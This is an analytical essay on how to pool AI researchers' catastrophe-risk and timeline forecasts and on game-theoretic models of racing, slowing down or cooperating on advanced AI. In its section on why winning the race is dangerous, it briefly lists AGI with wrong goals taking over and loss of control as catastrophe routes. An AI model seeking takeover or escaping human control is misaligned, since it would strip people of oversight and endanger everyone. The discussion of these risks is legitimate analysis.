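In the 2023 ESPAI, one set of answers about extinction or disempowerment had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Someone who needs a single number has to choose between them and weigh that choice against the superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI safety leaders' 25% and forecasts based on models rather than surveys. Every way of combining answers assumes something about who is likely to be right, so no formula can settle how to weigh them.

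### Five respondents and three pooling rules

Suppose five people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%. These people are invented, but their median and mean match ESPAI's. The median is 5%, and the mean is

(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 20 + 55) / 5 = 81.1 / 5 ≈ 16.2%

Another pooling rule, the geometric mean of the odds, starts by turning each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*):

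| Probability | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001001 |
| 1% | 0.010101 |
| 5% | 0.052632 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 1.2222 |

Multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

⁵√(0.001001 × 0.010101 × 0.052632 × 0.25 × 1.2222) ≈ 0.0439

Turned back into a probability, this is 0.0439 / 1.0439, or about 4.2%.

If the first person writes 0% instead of 0.1%, their odds are 0, so the product is 0 and the pooled risk is 0%, whatever the other four think. The median stays at 5% and the mean at 16.2%. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. Using 1% gives a pooled risk of 6.5%, while using one in a million gives 1.1%.

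Adamczewski couldn't use the rule on ESPAI's timelines because, for nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

### The case for each rule

The mean is the right rule if you think that one of the five is correct and have no idea which. Each then has a one in five chance of being right, so the probability of catastrophe is

⅕ × 0.1% + ⅕ × 1% + ⅕ × 5% + ⅕ × 20% + ⅕ × 55% ≈ 16.2%

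It also suits anyone who compares expected losses. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of *L*, the average of the five expected losses is 16.2% of *L*.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* also argues for taking the mean of experts' probabilities, partly because the results stay consistent. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. The mean gives every event 33.3%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each one 32.5%, which adds up to only 97.5%. One reader replied that you can rescale the numbers to reach 100%. The author objected that the answer for the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

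Another reader offered a counterexample. Nine people say that a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Now suppose the question is whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine people guess 1 in 100 million from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that it occurs in every variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. In this second case the outlier is the person to listen to, but the numbers are the same in both, so you can't tell from them alone which case you are in.

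The same uncertainty applies to our five respondents. The one answer of 55% contributes 11 of the 16.2 percentage points in the mean. If that answer was careless, the mean of the other four, 6.5%, is a better estimate.

The median protects against careless answers, since nearly half the respondents could write nonsense without pushing it outside the range of the sensible answers. It is also easy to interpret, because at least half the respondents think the risk is that high or higher. But it doesn't reflect how far above it the higher estimates are.

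The geometric mean of the odds is more sensitive than the mean to very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, two forecasts of 1% and 10% have a mean of 5.5%. If the lower one falls tenfold, to 0.1%, the mean only drops to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of the odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. This is an advantage if people with extreme views tend to know more. One reader of the essay simulated experts who watch the same evidence build up but stop looking at different times. Those who watched longest usually gave the most extreme forecasts, and the geometric mean of the odds beat the mean. The same reader says that both it and the median also beat the mean on real yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

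The choice of pooling rule also depends on how serious different errors are. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) matches the mean with scores based on squared error, such as the Brier score, and the geometric mean of the odds with the logarithmic score, where the penalty is unlimited for giving 0% to an event that then happens. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) proves that, for each score, the matching rule guarantees the largest worst-case improvement over the individual experts' average score.

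The mean of the five respondents' forecasts, 16.2%, has a Brier score 0.043 better than the average of their individual scores, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The median, 5%, scores 0.067 better than that average if there is no catastrophe but 0.158 worse if there is one.

For AI risk, the mean seems best for comparing expected losses, and the median for describing what a typical researcher thinks. The geometric mean of the odds is hard to justify, because nobody has shown that people with extreme estimates of AI risk know more than the rest. A single answer of zero also makes the geometric mean zero, and in a survey of thousands somebody will almost always give that answer.

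### When not to combine at all

Risk analysts have worked on this problem for decades. *Combining Probability Distributions From Experts in Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Winkler, 1999) discusses a variety of methods, and *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* (Keith, 1996) raised the question for climate research. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a talk that draws on his 2014 review of how policymakers use and abuse expert judgement, Morgan thinks it is generally better to show the range of experts' views than to combine them. He warns that if experts hold very different models of how the world works, the combined forecast may not represent anybody's opinion.

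He is firmer about one case. Analysts should "definitely not" combine experts' distributions and then feed them into a non-linear model. Even multiplying two probabilities can go wrong in this way:

| | Chance of HLMI this century | Chance of catastrophe, given HLMI | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Expert B | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Average of each column | 50% | 25.5% | 3% |

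Expert A thinks HLMI is easy to build and easy to control, while expert B thinks both are hard. The average of their overall risks is about 3%. But an analyst who averages the first two columns separately and multiplies the results gets 50% × 25.5%, or almost 13%, far above either expert's own figure. This happens because the calculation combines A's high chance of HLMI with B's high danger, a pair of beliefs that neither expert holds. When a calculation has several steps, analysts should complete it for each expert before averaging the results.

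Morgan's kind of study is very different from ESPAI. He interviews a few experts, chosen to cover all the major schools of thought, and doesn't try to get a representative sample. He asks for extreme values before the best estimate, because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay too close to it. He also pushes back on their answers. In his example, a colleague says that driving to the airport takes 45 minutes at most, then remembers a trip that took 60 and settles on 65. A junior researcher who has just reviewed the literature often comes along and points out when an answer conflicts with published results.

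Nobody challenged ESPAI's respondents this way during the 16 minutes they spent on the survey. A survey like ESPAI is better for finding out how common an opinion is, while long interviews are better for finding out whether there are good reasons for it.

### Why thousands of answers are not thousands of observations

*The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* reports that practitioners want at least six experts and think the benefit of adding more starts to fall after twelve. Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* gives a similar number for science and engineering studies, which usually rely on about ten carefully chosen people. ESPAI had 2,778 respondents, but it isn't hundreds of times more informative about the future than a panel of that size.

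Averaging removes errors that point in different directions. It does nothing about an error that everybody shares, just as a thousand readings from one faulty thermometer are no better than one. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two respondents. In terms of accuracy, *n* respondents are then worth only

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

independent ones:

| People asked | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
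|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 738 (ESPAI 2022) | 88 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 (ESPAI 2023) | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between respondents' errors is only 0.1, the 2023 survey is worth about ten independent opinions, and the 2,040 respondents added since 2022 contribute a tenth of one opinion. Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is unlikely to be tiny, because AI researchers read the same papers, use the same models and follow the same news. As a group, their forecasts for mathematics were also more than 20 years too late, which couldn't happen if their errors mostly cancelled out.

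Shared errors can persist even in fields with excellent data. Morgan shows that for over two decades, the uncertainty ranges around particle physicists' recommended values for the speed of light did not include today's best measurement.

If experts had independent evidence, the combined answer could be more extreme than any of theirs. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which everyone starts at 50%, then two experts find separate evidence and each move to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by 3 to 1, so together it favours "no" by 9 to 1, and the right answer is 10%. If both had read the same study, the right answer would still be 25%. A thousand researchers who all say 5% are more like the two experts who read the same study.

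The large sample is still useful for measuring opinion and testing question wording. But adding a dozen people whose errors have different causes, such as economists, security specialists and historians of technology, would probably improve accuracy more than adding another thousand machine learning researchers.

The combined estimate depends on how the groups are weighted. The 655 ESPAI respondents who were asked about the next 100 years gave a mean risk of 14.4%, and the 59 safety leaders gave 34% for a somewhat broader question. The combined mean is 16% if every person counts equally and 24% if the two groups count equally, but no evidence supports either weighting.

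One solution is to weight people by how well they answer test questions with known answers. Resources reports that experts' accuracy differs by more than chance, and that weighting by accuracy improved the prediction in one of its examples. This might improve forecasts of AI's abilities, but it would probably do little for the risk figures, since the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found almost no connection between accuracy on short-range questions and estimates of extinction risk.

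### What AI researchers are experts in

Morgan's first condition for asking experts to predict something is that somebody has expertise in predicting it. Many people know a great deal about a subject but cannot forecast it. He is most doubtful about questions whose answers depend on how individuals and societies behave.

People who build AI systems know what current methods do well, which problems remain unsolved after years of work and how models fail in testing. This prepares them well to judge whether a system could do a certain task in three years. It helps them much less in judging whether a government would shut down a dangerous system, whether a rival would cheat on an agreement or how voters would react to mass unemployment.

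A single figure for catastrophe mixes the two kinds of question. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that someone builds very capable AI and a 20% chance that its developers then fail to control it. If that happens, there is a 25% chance that nobody stops the system in time:

0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 4.5%

The first two numbers are at least partly technical, but the third depends mostly on governments, companies and luck. If the third could plausibly be between 5% and 80%, the overall risk could be between 0.9% and 14.4%, even if the researcher is exactly right about the technology.

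Asking the people who know most about each question would help, but multiplying their answers is risky, as the table of experts A and B shows. An AI researcher and a diplomat may be imagining quite different systems, so they would have to answer about the same detailed scenario.

According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, there is no empirical basis for deciding how much forecasting skill should count compared with knowledge of the field.

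### Should trends and models override a survey?

ESPAI's published timelines date from October 2023. Other methods use newer data and mostly give earlier dates. According to the same review, Metaculus users moved their median date for AGI from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though their definition of AGI is easier to meet than most. An influential model based on computing power put the median around 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and versions with updated trends give dates around 2030.

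Extending a benchmark trend is the simplest of these methods. If AI can now do tasks of length *h*, and this length doubles every *d* months, it will reach length *H* after

*d* × log₂(*H* / *h*) months

In December 2025, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was about seven months, but progress may have sped up since, so the table also shows four:

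| Task length | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | September 2027 | December 2026 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | around the end of 2030 | autumn 2028 |

The calculation is easy to check, but it doesn't determine which task length counts as human-level AI. Choosing a year-long task instead of a week-long one moves the date by more than three years at the slower rate. The result also depends on the trend continuing and on success on tests carrying over to real work.

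Explicit models are meant to include factors that a trend line leaves out, especially AI speeding up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) present the AI Futures Project's forecasts from November 2026. They all think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. At roughly that point, a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

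The biggest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. They used several methods to project when automated researchers would arrive. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027.

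Forecasts like these can reasonably override a survey from 2023 because they use evidence that the respondents couldn't have had. Their assumptions are also written down, so critics can change one and see how the forecast changes. Events will soon show whether the forecasts are right. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own *AI 2027* scenario and found that measurable progress was running at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which is close enough to deserve attention.

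However, the agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several depend on the same METR report, and others on figures from a single company, so they share errors just as survey respondents do. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn of possible modelling errors but doubt these would change the main conclusions.

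The model's own failure is more worrying. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure like this if the speed-up was real, and a 10% chance of reporting it by mistake if it wasn't. For someone who believed the August model, the chance that it was real would be at most

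(0.04 × 0.6) / (0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 20%

The group decided instead that the model had been wrong, though it could not establish why. The group may well be right, but then it is hard to put much trust in the same model's new date.

The forecasts also change a lot. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his timeline from about 2027 to about 2030. By August 2026 he gave automated researchers a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and in November he expected them in 2027. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is reasonable, but a government can't redesign a ten-year programme every few months to match.

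A compromise is to treat the survey and the model as two experts and average their probabilities. ESPAI's combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by the end of 2027. The middle of the AI Futures Project's range for white-collar automation by then is 50%. Someone who gives the model a weight of only 20% gets

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%

With equal weights, the result is 30%. This is crude, because HLMI includes physical work and is harder to achieve. But even if you don't trust the model much, it nearly doubles the estimated chance of very capable AI within about a year, so you could ignore it only if you were almost certain it was wrong.

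### Carrying a range through the decision

A planner can often avoid choosing a pooling rule by taking a low and a high estimate through the whole decision and checking whether the best option changes. For the five invented respondents, leaving out the lowest and highest answers gives a range of 1% to 20%. Suppose a safeguard would remove the entire risk. It is worth buying if its cost, as a share of the loss it prevents, is lower than the risk:

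| Cost of the safeguard, as a share of the loss | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | buy | buy |
| 10% | don't buy | buy |
| 30% | don't buy | don't buy |

The median of 5% and the mean of 16.2% lead to the same decision if the cost is 0.5% or 30%. At a cost of 10%, buying is worthwhile on the mean but not on the median, so an official who presents only one of them makes the decision for everyone else.

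The same reasoning applies to dates. Adamczewski's range for the probability of full automation by 2048 is 1% to 60%. At 1%, preparing by then is worthwhile only if the harm from being unprepared would be more than 100 times the burden of preparing, while at 60%, 1.7 times is enough.

When the best choice varies across the range of answers, it makes sense to look for an option that works well at both ends. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends investments that would be useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. It also suggests deciding in advance which events should prompt a review of the plan, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

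The range should leave out the most extreme answers, because in a large survey the lowest and highest will usually be 0% and 100%, and almost every decision would change somewhere between them. But this can exclude the one respondent who has looked up the virus. If including the 55% answer would change the decision, the planner should ask that respondent for their reasons before leaving it out.

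## Do the reported risks argue for racing, slowing down or cooperating?

In the 2023 ESPAI, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. With plausible numbers for everything else, a government should race if it believes the median and slow down if it believes the mean. The decision depends even more on how bad it would be if a rival won, which surveys of AI researchers don't measure. In several economic models, competitors may keep racing even after all of them have concluded that the risk is too high.

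### A small payoff model

Suppose that building advanced AI first and safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If a rival gets there first and nothing goes wrong, the result is worth *v*. A choice that gives a chance *w* of winning and a risk *r* of catastrophe is then worth

(1 − *r*) × [*w* + (1 − *w*)*v*]

Say that racing gives a 60% chance of winning. A unilateral slowdown cuts this to 30% but, to be generous, removes all the risk. If *v* is 0.6, the two choices are worth

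Racing: (1 − *r*) × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.84 × (1 − *r*)

Slowing down alone: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72

Racing is better only while its risk is below 14.3%. At ESPAI's median of 5%, racing is worth 0.798, which beats 0.72. At the mean of 16.2% it is worth 0.704, so slowing down is better. (This treats the survey figure as the risk from racing, although it also covers slower futures, so the figure for a flat-out race may be higher.)

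The threshold has a simple form. If *w*₁ is the chance of winning by racing and *w*₂ the chance after slowing down, it is

*r*\* = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(1 − *v*) / [*w*₁ + (1 − *w*₁)*v*]

The numerator is the benefit of racing, which is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better winning is than losing. If slowing down reduced the chance of winning only from 60% to 50%, the threshold would fall to 4.8%, and even the median risk estimate would be high enough to justify slowing down.

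The generous assumption deserves a closer look, because a rival who keeps racing can still cause the catastrophe. Suppose your own careful win carries no risk but a rival's win carries the full *r*. Slowing down alone is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − *r*) × *v*, and the thresholds change:

| Value of a rival's safe win (*v*) | Race below this risk, if slowing down alone removes all the danger | Race below this risk, if a rival's win is still dangerous |
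|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 14.3% | 28.6% |
| 0.9 (nearly as good as winning) | 3.1% | 9.1% |

With *v* at 0.6 and a dangerous rival, neither a 5% nor a 16.2% risk justifies slowing down unilaterally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The table shows that this could be a rational choice for officials with a low enough *v*. The national security survey asked people directly for the highest risk they would accept, and the calculation behind the table is one way to work it out.

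A joint slowdown is easier to justify. If everyone slows together and your chance of winning stays at 60%, the part of the formula in square brackets doesn't change, so any reduction in *r* makes the slowdown better. Cutting the risk from 5% to 4% raises the value from 0.798 to 0.806, and the value would also rise for any other positive *v*.

A leader may doubt that its chance of winning would stay the same, since a pause gives the other side time to catch up. If a joint slowdown reduced the leader's chance from 60% to 50%, it would have to cut a 5% risk to about 0.25% to be worthwhile for the leader, but a 16.2% risk only to 12%. So the leader has the most to lose from an agreement, and its estimate of the risk matters most when it decides whether to accept one.

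### Delay, cheating and worse outcomes

The model leaves out the benefits that people lose while they wait. Lowering the risk from 5% to 4% is worth at most about 1% of the value of a good outcome. For someone who counts many future generations, that 1% far outweighs a few years of delay. But the delay could easily be the greater loss to someone who mainly cares about people alive today, some of whom will die of diseases that AI might have cured. A reader of the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that an ageing decision-maker might selfishly hope that superintelligence arrives in time to save his own life.

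It also leaves out cheating. Suppose an agreement halves the risk if both sides keep it, but if the rival cheats, the full risk returns and your chance of winning drops to 30%. With *v* at 0.6 and a risk of 5%, signing is better than racing only if the chance of cheating is below 16%. With a risk of 16.2%, signing is still better at a 40% chance of cheating. People who think the danger is large should therefore be willing to sign weaker agreements than those who think it is small, although the campaigners who most fear AI often want the strictest terms.

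Finally, some outcomes may be worse than 0. If the average catastrophe were worth −1, because some would involve lasting suffering on a huge scale, the original threshold would fall from 14.3% to 6.5%. But a person who thinks a rival's permanent dictatorship would be worse than extinction has a negative *v*. If *v* is −0.2, racing is better up to a risk of 69%. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore have very different thresholds.

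### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an influential case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps matched only by nuclear weapons. He warns that authoritarian governments could use it to conquer other countries and control their own people completely. On this view *v* is close to 0, and racing makes sense unless catastrophe is more likely than not.

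He also argues that racing and safety need not conflict. In his view, the greatest danger is a tight race in which neither side dares to be careful, whereas a comfortable lead gives the democracies a margin for error. A country two years ahead could spend one year testing its systems and still finish first. This challenges the payoff model, which assumes that the faster choice is riskier.

His plan works only if the leader keeps its lead and then uses it to work on safety, and neither is certain. *How did Leopold do?*, a review from March 2026 that relied largely on an AI model, finds that competition with China intensified as he predicted, but that he didn't foresee China innovating independently or openly available models doing so well at the frontier. Both developments make a long lead harder to keep.

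Aschenbrenner expects the leading country to have the self-control to use its lead to pause. Yet he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see how much it could gain by breaking out first. These views are compatible, since a leader that pauses while comfortably ahead gives up less than a country that trusts a treaty. Still, the leader would have to resist the same temptation that he thinks would destroy a treaty, and it can never be quite sure how far behind the others are.

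Another objection to slowing down is that the wrong people would do it. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarises Scott Alexander's version, which is that if the AI safety community slows anything, it will mostly be progress in the United States, and people elsewhere will take the lead. The right-hand column of the table shows this case, in which the careful developer falls behind and the danger remains.

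*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but presents some of the best arguments for speed. One is that safety research may depend on progress at the frontier. Researchers need capable systems to study, since results from weaker ones may not carry over, and they may need capable systems to help with the research. If so, delaying AI by a year adds much less than a year of safety work. Another argument is that faster development would bring the benefits of well-behaved AGI sooner.

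The US government has put a similar preference for speed into an order. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, describes military AI as a race and tells officials to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also tells them to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, weigh risks as though the country were at war, and remove "blockers", including obstacles in testing and certification. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy later adopted the same trade-off in a strategy that would put language models and AI agents on warships.

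The memo doesn't estimate either risk, and it is about using AI in the armed forces, not building AGI. A targeting system that goes wrong can kill people, but commanders can withdraw it, and the harm doesn't automatically spread to everyone else, so the department could be right about planning software and still be wrong about AGI. Citing the memo as an official judgement that the race to AGI is worth the risk overstates its scope, though the department may well have the same attitude towards AGI.

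### The argument that winning is dangerous too

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to build AGI is a mistake, even for the likely winner. They at first accept their opponents' assumptions that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give whoever controls it enough power to dominate the world, that national security depends on who controls it, and that others are racing.

They define a catastrophe as the death of at least 100 million people, or something comparably bad, and describe five ways in which AI could cause one:

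- AGI with the wrong goals takes over.
- Whoever controls an obedient AGI uses it to dominate everyone else.
- A country starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its users want.

They argue that these dangers rest on different assumptions, so a reader who dismisses one has little reason to dismiss the rest. They don't assign probabilities, but five independent risks of 4% each, for example, would make a combined risk of 18%. That is above the 14.3% threshold, even though each risk alone is well below it.

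The war scenario is the most awkward for supporters of racing because it follows from their own premise that losing means permanent domination. A country that believes this and expects to lose has a strong reason to attack first. If the leading country convinces its rivals that the winner will take everything, it therefore makes an attack on itself more likely. ESPAI's respondents may not have included such a war in their answers, since it isn't obviously a result of "future AI advances".

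Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later withdraw some of what they granted. They question whether AGI would allow complete domination. If the loser kept its independence, *v* might be 0.9 and the threshold between 3% and 9%. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but think this certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour influences its opponent. In 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had started. That position is harder to defend now, and the Pentagon's memo must make it harder for Chinese officials to believe that the United States would hold back.

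Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, has argued since before its 2023 round that the arms race comparison is misleading. In an ordinary arms race, she wrote in TIME in 2023, one side can get ahead and win, but here "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares the situation instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, which everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks a sprint might break the ice but considers sprinting anyway, because Bob might sprint and would be less careful.

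Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what would benefit them. If chess champions play chess at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, it isn't really a chess tournament, however hard they play. Similarly, companies can race even if racing is a bad strategy for each of them. Grace compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get one first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

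This is a good reply to anyone who says "they are racing, so we have to". It doesn't show that racing is a mistake, since advanced AI might turn out to be beneficial. Whether racing is a mistake depends on factors Grace lists in TIME, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one side's precautions protect everybody, how bad it is to come second and how others respond. ESPAI doesn't estimate any of these.

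Grace also notes that most people don't care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a lot. In the model, the public's *v* in a race between two American companies is close to 1, so almost any avoidable risk is too much. An investor's *v* may be close to 0, which gives a threshold of 50%. Most of the people who decide how fast a company goes are in the investor's position.

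### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

People who argue for racing usually treat AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. In the original story, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both stay silent than if they both betray. If AI development works like this, each country should race even though both would prefer that neither did.

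In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, but a hunter on his own can catch only a rabbit. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise. Neither is tempted to betray a reliable partner, so the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about whether the other will cooperate.

Belief in a high shared risk can turn the first game into the second. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show this with a model they built at RAND, an American research organisation. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates still has a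 chance *x* of being first, but less than half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

If this gain is larger than *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the structure of a stag hunt. Take *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, so that the gain is 0.2 × 6, or 1.2:

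| You | Your rival | Your payoff if *c* = 1 | Your payoff if *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold back | holds back | 7 | 7 |
| accelerate | holds back | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| hold back | accelerates | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| accelerate | accelerates | 6 | 5 |

When *c* is 1, accelerating is better whether the rival holds back (7.2 against 7) or accelerates (6 against 4.8), so both accelerate and each gets 6 instead of the 7 they would get if both held back. When *c* is 2, holding back is better if the rival also holds back (7 against 6.2).

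But if the rival accelerates, accelerating is still your best response, however large *c* becomes, because you will suffer *c* either way and accelerating gives you an even chance of the prize. In this model, fear of catastrophe makes cooperation possible but not certain.

How much would you have to trust the other side? If *p* is the probability that your rival holds back, you should hold back too when

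*p* > (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*

With these numbers, an agreement requires 60% confidence in the rival if the loss is 2, but only 30% if the loss is 4. High risk estimates therefore lower the trust an agreement needs, which is their most hopeful implication.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the turning point as a probability of doom. Suppose winning is worth *W*, doom costs *D*, and nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. Breaking a pact that your rival is keeping pays only if the chance of doom is below

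*W* / (*W* + *D*)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, both sides prefer keeping the pact once the chance of doom exceeds 10%. At ESPAI's median of 5%, doom would have to be more than 19 times as bad, but at the mean of 16.2%, a little over five times would be enough. The essay replies to Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". That would be right for someone who thinks winning is at least as good as doom is bad, but few voters would accept such a bet on their behalf.

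This formula doesn't include how bad it would be to lose, although *v* was important in the payoff model. If both sides keep the pact, nobody loses the race, so the only question is whether trying to win is worth the risk. The harm from losing matters when one side suspects that the other will break the pact. Fear of a rival's victory therefore gives a side good reason to insist on inspections but little reason to refuse to negotiate.

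Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and this assumption matters. Suppose Washington and Beijing both privately put *c* at 2, but each believes the other puts it at 1. Each will expect the other to accelerate, because that is the best move for a country that thinks *c* is 1. Both will then accelerate, although each would have held back if it had known what the other thought. This mistake is easy to make without a large survey of researchers in China.

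Abraham and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the model. A country that comes second might copy the winner cheaply, which would reduce the reward for being first. A rushed project might also cause an accident and a public backlash, and end up slower than a careful one.

### Racing at a loss

In a race with many firms, each can have an incentive to continue even when it no longer expects AGI to be good for it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI.

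When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm devotes more of its share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves, but they race anyway. In an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Wioletta Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

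An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, doom is a loss of 300 for every firm, and ten firms have pushed the risk of doom up to 30%. Even the winner's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300, or −20, so every firm would be better off if AGI never arrived. But a firm that leaves the race gives up a one in ten chance of winning, worth 0.1 × 0.7 × 100, or 7, and still faces an expected loss of 90 if the risk doesn't change. Leaving is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than 2.3 percentage points, and one firm's exit might not do that.

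The number of firms also determines whether limits on computing power help. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few competitors, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of them into safety. Beyond the critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI less safe. Restricting access to chips could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded market but increase it in one with two or three firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

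A more encouraging result is that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. This contradicts the common fear that they would speed up to take advantage. But a company that can easily reverse its safety policy can't make a very credible commitment.

*Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) reaches a similarly bleak conclusion in a different way. It models a game in which players decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before they use it against each other. Tighter restrictions make a disaster less likely but also make the technology less powerful. Players remain very reckless even if they fear being wiped out much more than they value winning.

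### Tan's suicide region

Tan (2025) takes the argument furthest in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. He argues that fear of a disaster, however terrible, need not stop the race if the disaster would hit everyone equally, because the harm appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

Imagine two players, with a prize worth 100 to whoever deploys AGI first and nothing to the other. Suppose deployment by either of them has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that costs each player 500, an expected cost of 150:

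| | Disaster costs 500 | Disaster costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| You deploy first | 100 − 150 = −50 | 100 − 300 = −200 |
| Your rival deploys first | 0 − 150 = −150 | 0 − 300 = −300 |
| Advantage of being first | 100 | 100 |

Doubling the harm from the disaster makes both outcomes much worse but leaves the advantage of being first at 100. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster enlarges this region, because more projects have a negative expected value while the players' reason to hurry is as strong as before.

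The table leaves out the case in which nobody deploys, which would be worth 0, better than every outcome shown. Tan omits it on purpose because, he says, Abraham and colleagues study countries that are still deciding whether to race, whereas his players are already racing and take the opponent's acceleration for granted. His result is the lower half of the RAND table, where the rival accelerates and *c* makes no difference. So the two models don't really conflict, but they rest on different assumptions about whether it is too late to influence the other side.

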